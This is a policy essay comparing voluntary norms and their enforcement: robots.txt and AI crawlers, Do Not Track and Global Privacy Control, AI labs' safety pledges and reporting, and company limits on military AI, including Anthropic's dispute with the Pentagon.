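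The argument for an exemption has some merit. Koster's proposal covered programs that roam the web on their own, and nobody expects a person's browser to check robots.txt before opening a page. A chatbot that opens one page for one reader arguably does the same job as a browser. But the reader of the chatbot's answer usually never visits the site, so the owner pays to serve the request and gets nothing in return. Owners had also been relying on OpenAI's earlier statement. This kind of erosion is harder to punish than secret crawling because the company announced the change openly.

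Many site owners now block bots instead of relying on requests. Liu and colleagues estimate that 14 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites were actively blocking Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that, from 15 September, it would block training crawlers and live agents by default on new customers' pages that carry advertising. It also threatened to withdraw trusted status from bots that abuse owners' stated preferences. Exclusion from a fifth of the web's domains could harm an AI company far more than a single owner's disapproval.

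Google and Apple each use one crawler for several purposes, so a site owner who blocks it to prevent AI training may also disappear from search results. Both companies let owners refuse training alone, but only through an entry in robots.txt, so owners still depend on the companies to comply voluntarily.

### What force the file has in law

American courts have so far given more protection to barriers than to requests. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for ignoring its robots.txt file, under the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that bans circumventing technical controls on access to copyrighted work. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". The court then refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim, because the new version would fail too (Stein, 2025).

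In 2026 another court largely allowed Reddit's case under the same statute to proceed. Reddit accuses Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi of bypassing the puzzles and bot detection that guard Google's search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court held such a system can plausibly count as an access control even though people can read the same pages freely. The ruling came early in the case, and Reddit has not yet proved its allegations.

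Neither ruling makes robots.txt legally irrelevant. The law professor Goldman points out in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the Ziff Davis decision depended on the wording of one statute. Courts have not settled how the file affects claims of trespass or computer misuse, although Goldman expects scrapers to cite the decision in those cases too.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for automated analysis unless the rights holder has expressly reserved them, in machine-readable form if they are online. The AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting those reservations. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice commit to obeying robots.txt. The EU's AI Office supervises compliance with the Act's requirement whether or not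 a company has signed the code, with effective enforcement powers from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

A ban in robots.txt can therefore have legal consequences in Europe, but its exact scope is unsettled. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a German appeal court ruling that a reservation of rights must be something machines can act on automatically. Robots.txt can tell a named crawler to keep out, but it has no standard way to permit search and forbid training. An IETF group set out to define terms for this, but by late 2025 its draft contained only two, and members were not close to agreeing on either. The EU's Court of Justice also had a case pending on how the copyright exception applies to AI. If lawmakers require companies to respect a signal before anyone has agreed what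 it means, companies can dispute its meaning instead of the duty. Do Not Track, which had no law behind it, had already run into the same problem.

### Do Not Track, 2010–2019

Advertising companies track people from site to site, often with cookies, small files that a browser stores and sends back. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed the idea of a single browser setting to refuse tracking. Firefox introduced one in 2011. When a user switched it on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every page request. In February 2012, at a White House event, the main alliance of advertising trade groups promised to honour such a setting.

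The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, had formed a working group to decide what a site should do when it received a Do Not Track signal. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data on people's browsing across sites. Advertisers were willing to stop using the data to choose advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research, which would have meant still tracking people who had asked not to be tracked.

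Microsoft then announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers objected that the signal would no longer show that the user had made a choice. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft standard, agreed, and wrote a patch that made the widely used Apache server software ignore the signal from that browser. The advertising alliance told its members they need not honour it either. Microsoft's supporters could reply that people who had never opened the settings menu had not chosen to be tracked. The default also made the signal too expensive for advertisers to honour, because it would come from every user of a major browser instead of the few who looked for the setting.

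The alliance left the working group in 2013, and Microsoft dropped its default in 2015. A few companies honoured the signal, including Twitter, which stopped in 2017. The only notable law on the subject, passed in California in 2013, required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by saying that it ignored it. The consortium closed the group in January 2019, citing a lack of adoption. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards because trackers could use the signal to help tell one browser from another.

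### Global Privacy Control, 2020–2026

In October 2020 a group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers launched Global Privacy Control (GPC). Technically it is almost the same as Do Not Track, a line reading "Sec-GPC: 1". The main difference is that the California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to refuse the sale or sharing of their personal information, and businesses covered by the Act must treat the signal as an exercise of that right. Liu and colleagues note that GPC's designers were responding to legal duties of this kind, while the people whose work AI crawlers copy have no equally clear rules to rely on.

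Comparing Do Not Track with GPC is close to a natural experiment on the effect of legal force, but the two signals also differ in other ways. GPC makes a narrower request, which is easier to honour because a site can still record a visit for its own use. GPC also reaches fewer people by default, because Chrome and Safari had no built-in setting for it in spring 2026, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

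An early test found that 54 of 464 sites, or about 12 per cent, complied with GPC. By April 2024, researchers at Wesleyan University had crawled 11,708 sites and found that about 45 per cent of those they could assess complied. They mainly read the codes in which sites record whether a visitor has opted out, and these may not reflect what the sites' advertising partners then did with the data. The two tests also covered different sets of sites, so they are better evidence that compliance rose than of how much it rose.

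In March 2026 the privacy company webXray checked the cookies set by 7,587 sites popular in California, visiting them with and without the opt-out signal, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). Despite the signal, 55 per cent of the sites set advertising cookies, according to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* (2026). The failure rate was 86 per cent for Google, 69 per cent for Meta and 50 per cent for Microsoft, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds*.

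WebXray's 55 per cent figure does not mean that compliance has stayed at 45 per cent since 2024. WebXray counted cookies, not recorded opt-outs, and the sites that passed could include some that would not have set an advertising cookie anyway. Setting a cookie is also not in itself an illegal sale of data. Microsoft told The Markup that it needs some cookies for operational purposes and does opt users out of sharing data for personalised advertising. Google said the audit misunderstood its products. Tim Libert, who runs webXray and used to work on cookie policy at Google, rejected that. WebXray markets its tool to litigators, so it has an interest in finding breaches. Still, compliance would be high only if these objections accounted for a very large number of the cookies.

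### Fines and the chance of getting one

California has punished some companies. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026, both after ignoring GPC signals, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*. Disney must also run a compliance monitoring programme for three years, as Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026) explains. In March 2026 the state's privacy agency announced a $1.10 million penalty against PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to school events, over tracking and ineffective opt-out procedures. Coblentz's *2026 Spring Privacy Report* (2026) also lists earlier cases against Honda, the clothing company Todd Snyder and the health website Healthline. These cases concerned opt-outs more generally, and not all of them depended on GPC.

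The fines are large enough to matter to most websites, but few have received one. WebXray estimated the total liability of the sites it found in breach at $5.8 billion, or about $1.4 million for each of roughly 4,200 sites. If regulators penalised ten of those sites a year, chosen at random, the expected penalty would be about $3,300 a year per site. A site that earned more than that from the extra tracking would still profit by ignoring the signal. Because regulators do not choose at random, a company as prominent as Disney runs a much higher risk than this average, and a small publisher runs almost none.

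The fines have fallen on the businesses that run websites, but a few suppliers provide much of the tracking code. WebXray's engineers think that slight changes to that code would fix the failures they found at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some site owners may believe they already comply because they bought a tool to manage visitors' choices. Pixel Envy reports that three such tools, all certified by Google, still allowed tracking in 77 to 91 per cent of cases when users declined it. One successful case against a major supplier could therefore change more sites than dozens of cases against its customers.

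Even with these gaps, the law defined what a site must do on receiving the signal, which nine years of discussion about Do Not Track had failed to do. Advertisers could no longer stall the scheme by disputing what the signal meant. The law also let officials punish companies that ignored the signal, and many more sites now record opt-outs than in the first tests. But most of the sites webXray visited still set advertising cookies after a visitor had opted out, which suggests that legal force without frequent inspection achieves only partial compliance. To increase the number of people who send the signal, California enacted a law in October 2025 that requires browsers to offer an opt-out setting from 1 January 2027, which will bring the signal to Chrome and Safari.

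## 2019–2025: AI developers' research norms and signed pledges

Outsiders depend largely on what an AI company publishes to learn how it tests a model before release. They have no record comparable to the server logs that let website owners check whether a crawler obeys their instructions. Publication norms therefore matter a great deal in AI, and they changed quickly between 2019 and 2025.

### From open publication to closed models

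In the 2010s AI researchers normally published their methods, and often their models, so that others could check the work and build on it. But in February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in a text. It released only a paper and a small version, fearing that people would use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Many researchers called the decision a publicity stunt that made the work harder to verify, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Specialists in AI policy mostly welcomed it.

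OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI spaced out the releases to have time to study the risks and benefits of each size. Partners at Cornell University found that readers rated text from the largest version only slightly more credible than text from the next largest, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. Another partner found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

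Several groups could easily have ended the delay by publishing their own copies of GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated it. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with the company and other researchers. Two other teams also held back their larger models. Szilard had failed to persuade Joliot to hold back in 1939, but Joliot was competing for a discovery and for funding, whereas in 2019 there was hardly any market for a program like GPT-2. The restraint was also short, as other groups had released larger models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give later developers a test case.

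By March 2023 language models were a major business. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asks OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, which reason had driven the company to close its models. He answers that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason and that the field was "in the competitive phase", though he expected safety to become the obvious reason later. His answer is good evidence that commerce mattered more at the time, because it was less flattering to OpenAI than the official explanation. Some critics told The Verge that the secrecy made safeguards harder to develop.

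Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, followed in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, citing seven current and former scientists, that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research. Fortune (2026) reports that some strategically sensitive papers faced a six-month embargo. Researchers at Zeki, which tracks where AI staff move, suspect that the new rules made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. That is hard to establish, since 14 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the previous year went to OpenAI, which had withheld the details of GPT-4.

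The norm of openness partly survived. Meta, for example, continued to release the weights of its Llama models, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. But each leading developer now decided for itself whether to publish its methods.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers began to disclose more about their models' risks even as they disclosed less about how they built them. OpenAI published a model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits, with the last version of GPT-2, and a longer "system card" with GPT-4. By 2025 people expected a leading developer to publish a safety report with each major model. The largest developers had also promised such reports in writing, though no American law yet required them.

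Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, while announcing that it beat competing models by "meaningful margins". On 2 April the company told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Two weeks later it published a six-page card, which one governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said a detailed technical report would come only after the 2.5 series became generally available. The public could already use the model, which Google called a preview. The longer report came in late June.

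In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, so that calling it a preview would no longer postpone the report. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among the model's testers. Google was faster with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates that model's card 18 November 2025, the day the model launched.

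Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, and Nolan reports no explanation from Meta. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without a system card. It did give the AI policy newsletter Transformer some information about its safety tests.

OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. When CyberScoop asked about this, a spokesperson pointed to a 2023 passage that limited the company's safety testing priorities to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The same phrase appears in the pledge OpenAI signed at the White House.

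### The White House pledge

Seven companies signed the White House's AI pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) sets out eight promises, including tests by outside experts, protection of model weights, and a public report on every significant new model within the pledge's scope. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. On the day of the signing, Fortune (2023) noted that the promises did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

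The phrase OpenAI relied on is ambiguous. "Current" could mean July 2023, and the text names GPT-4 as an example of a model already on the market. GPT-4.1 was more powerful than GPT-4, so on this reading OpenAI should have published a report. But "current" could also mean the day a model is released. The pledge would then exempt GPT-4.1 and any other model that was not the strongest in the world at its release, however many people used it. Nobody outside the companies had the authority to decide which reading was right. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the pledge was low on obligation, precision and delegation.

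The text was equally vague about timing. It required a report but set no deadline, so Google could publish a card three weeks late and a full report three months late without clearly breaking its commitment.

### The Seoul pledge

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed pledges at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the others as G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

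Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If it could not keep them below the thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which is a form of pause pledge. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments. However, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, lets them withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company judges for itself whether this exception applies.

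The promise to publish a framework was easier to check than anything in the White House pledge because it specified a document and a date. The date seems to have helped. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster and policy analyst Peter Wildeford describes a flurry of new frameworks during the Paris summit, including ones from Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft.

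Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to 20. By late 2025, 12 had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. IBM and Samsung had published related documents. METR counted nothing from the other six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Three of those six are Chinese, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) confirms that no Chinese signatory had kept the promise.

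Publishing a framework is only the first step in keeping the pledge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more critical of the wording, which was often too vague to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had complied. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outside reviewers check whether companies follow their frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

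### Scoring 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the White House pledge. It divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, and applies them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers scored every item separately and settled disagreements with the rest of the team.

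The researchers accepted only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not or if the researchers found no relevant documents.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was about 53 per cent, but scores varied widely between promises.

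| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous abilities, with outside experts | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
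| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |

One of the study's tables gives Palantir full marks for model weights, which makes the figure for that category 23 per cent. But the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which makes it 17 per cent.

The 92 per cent is misleading because half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, but the researchers still gave them full marks for labelling such output. Without those marks, the overall average falls from 53 to 50 per cent.

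### What a low score means

A company may score zero because it broke its promise, because it kept it without telling anyone, or because the promise was too vague or did not suit its business. The study cannot always distinguish between these explanations, but some of its results support one over another.

Secrecy probably explains part of the very low score on model weights. The companies had promised to protect the weights but not to describe how, and a description might help a thief. Some of the companies also do little model development of their own. Still, at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three indicators for this promise, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more without weakening their security.

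Companies cannot cite secrecy as an excuse for failing to report publicly, because they promised to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for publishing safety evaluations. The other 11 are the study's best evidence of broken promises, though a company that never released a model within the pledge's scope was not strictly required to report.

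The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 items, about a quarter, partly because the pledge did not define what counted as compliance. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. If two researchers who have studied the text disagree this often, a company can honestly believe it has complied when its critics believe it has not.

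The high scores also don't prove that the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the promises better. Studies of Responsible Care faced the same problem, but they could compare members' pollution with that of non-members, whereas this study had no comparison group.

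### A trial run for law, or a substitute

The Biden administration presented the pledge as a step towards binding obligations rather than an alternative to legislation. It called the promises "only a first step", and when eight more companies signed, the White House (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

Wildeford defends pledges on similar grounds. Legislators who regulate a poorly understood technology can easily require the wrong things, and a voluntary trial shows them which practices work. He notes that airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations before regulators made standards compulsory. A common practice can also gain legal force without a new statute, because courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. A developer that skipped a test most competitors perform would be easier to sue if its model caused harm.

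AI companies wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers then began to build reporting requirements around them, as Stelling and colleagues observe.

Critics answer that pledges use up the political effort that a law would need. Just after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that safety frameworks were useful but unenforceable, and did not deserve most of the AI safety movement's political energy. Wang and colleagues add that a pledge can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. One reader of the newsletter objected that a company that breaks a pledge may lose the trust of its staff and regulators or face claims that it misled customers and shareholders. The visible consequences for Google in 2025 were some bad publicity and a letter.

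It is hard to establish whether the pledges delayed legislation. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI safety in the two years after the first signing, but it might not have passed one without the pledges either. The pledges outlasted the executive order that the Biden administration was preparing alongside them, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

One weakness of this defence is that a trial teaches legislators little if they cannot see the results. More than a year after the first companies signed, researchers reviewing hundreds of documents could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as success, and that companies report on their progress, for example six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page matching each of its commitments to what it had done. Wildeford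 also doubts there is time for a long trial, because aviation had decades to turn its customs into rules, while AI systems have often gone from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years.

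## 2018–2026: company limits on military use of AI

The White House and Seoul pledges were vague enough for companies to dispute what they had promised. Several of the same companies had also adopted a clearer rule that customers could not use their AI for weapons or war, but most of them later abandoned it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026.

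### Google, OpenAI and Meta rewrite their rules

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It then published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The list also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google remained free to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

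In February 2025 Google deleted the whole list. In its new principles, the company promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights, but does not name any application it will refuse. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post, citing global competition for AI leadership and writing that "democracies should lead in AI development".

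Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications. That month the company removed those words but still told users not to harm people or "develop or use weapons". A spokesperson said there were "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency. By that December, OpenAI had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

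The terms for Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, forbid use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta kept this ban but made an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that democracies would benefit if American open models "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere". Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model. Meta had no practical means of enforcing its terms against them, so the ban mainly restrained users who were willing to obey it.

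Google and Meta were both describing a real problem, that some outsiders had never agreed to the restraint, but they also had commercial reasons to change their rules because the Pentagon was becoming a large customer. The people who had enforced the norm at Google had also lost influence. Google made its 2018 promise after a staff revolt, but in April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. All three companies changed their published terms openly, as OpenAI later did with robots.txt, and some of them have since openly weakened their pause pledges.

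### Anthropic's last two limits

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic later told a court it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's approval.

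After the talks broke down, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March. The government normally reserves that designation for entities linked to foreign adversaries, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Trump also told civilian agencies to stop using them.

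In this dispute a powerful customer penalised a company for keeping its limits. Suppose that, in the repeated game, such a customer cuts the payoff of every company that holds back by 1 each round. With the original payoffs and certain detection, the reward for joint restraint falls from 3 to 2, and the lowest d at which restraint survives rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the customer cuts the payoff by 2, joint restraint is worth no more to the companies than both going ahead, and it cannot survive however patient they are. Anthropic kept its limits anyway, presumably because it valued them for their own sake or for their effect on its reputation with staff and other customers.

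### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different statute, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, struck down one of the designations. The statute used for it defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that openly enforcing the terms of a contract did not qualify. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

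The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld this designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter.

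The majority's practical concern was reliability. Claude had already refused some requests from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an operation overseas. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's view that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

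Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Her objection to the breadth of the ruling is strong. Every supplier decides what its product will and won't do, and a supplier that discloses those limits, unlike a saboteur, gives the buyer a chance to go elsewhere. But the majority's worry about reliability would remain even if Congress narrowed the statute. Most contract terms forbid uses that the product can still perform. Anthropic could train its terms into the model, which made its promise harder to break but also gave the government its legal argument.

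On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling stands for now, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude despite Anthropic's victory in California.

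### Statutes, directives and contracts

An offer to allow "all lawful uses" is only as restrictive as the law. The laws of war bind US forces whatever technology they use, so a commander who deliberately attacks civilians with AI commits a crime. But no US statute bans autonomous weapons, and some of the more specific limits are much easier to change than others.

| Limit | Form | Who can change it |
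|---|---|---|
| Court orders for targeting Americans' communications in foreign intelligence work | Statute | Congress |
| AI should not compromise human action in carrying out a nuclear order | Statement of policy in a statute, with no penalty | Congress |
| The Pentagon must tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons | Statute | Congress |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon leaders |
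| How US forces choose targets | Military doctrine | The military's Joint Staff |
| No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic's terms, backed by training | Anthropic, though the Pentagon can buy elsewhere |

Congress has not prohibited AI from launching nuclear weapons. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy, with no penalty attached, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use these weapons. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop", and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A later president could abandon either commitment without asking Congress.

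The surveillance statutes also leave a gap, because agencies generally need a court order to intercept an American's communications but can buy location records from commercial data brokers. AI makes it far easier to combine such records into a profile of each person. Anthropic's limit could therefore rule out surveillance that existing law allows.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban such weapons, and its central phrase about human judgment has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para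 la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

Doctrine is even easier to change. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting guidance without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may be true of current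 practice, but no statute would stop the department from changing it.

### Who should decide

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also need to know before an operation what their software will do. If each supplier set its own rules, the armed forces would have to plan around several sets of restrictions, any of which might change with the next model version.

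These are good reasons for the Pentagon to refuse a supplier's terms and buy from somebody else, but weaker reasons to designate the supplier a security risk, which also affects its business with other contractors. In March 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to bar federal agencies from retaliating against technology companies that limit how customers use their products to reduce risks to Americans. It failed on a party-line vote.

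The argument for deferring to elected government is also weaker when the legislature has not decided the question. Until it does, "all lawful uses" leaves the choice largely to officials who can rewrite their own directive. Defenders of company limits argue that somebody should restrict military use in the meantime, and that a developer may know better than a general how often its model makes mistakes.

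Company limits have not lasted. Google's lasted less than seven years, and Anthropic had given up all but two of its restrictions before the government punished it for keeping those two. Company limits also cover only part of military AI. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. A ban on autonomous weapons does not apply when AI helps people choose a target and a person orders the attack. Company limits are most defensible as a stopgap, and the government would have a much stronger claim to set the rules alone if Congress had written any.

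### Bills that would write limits into law

The most advanced attempt is in the annual defence bill. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that would put the directive's review process into statute. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous systems, intervene and shut them down, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. The bill would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a ban that Representative Don Beyer and three other members of Congress had sought in 2023.

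The text follows a proposal by two senior Democrats and includes much of one by Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's aim as keeping lethal force under human authority. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, perhaps because it largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It protects less specifically against domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills do. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the systems work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If few inspectors are left to enforce the statutory duty, it may do little more than the current directive does.

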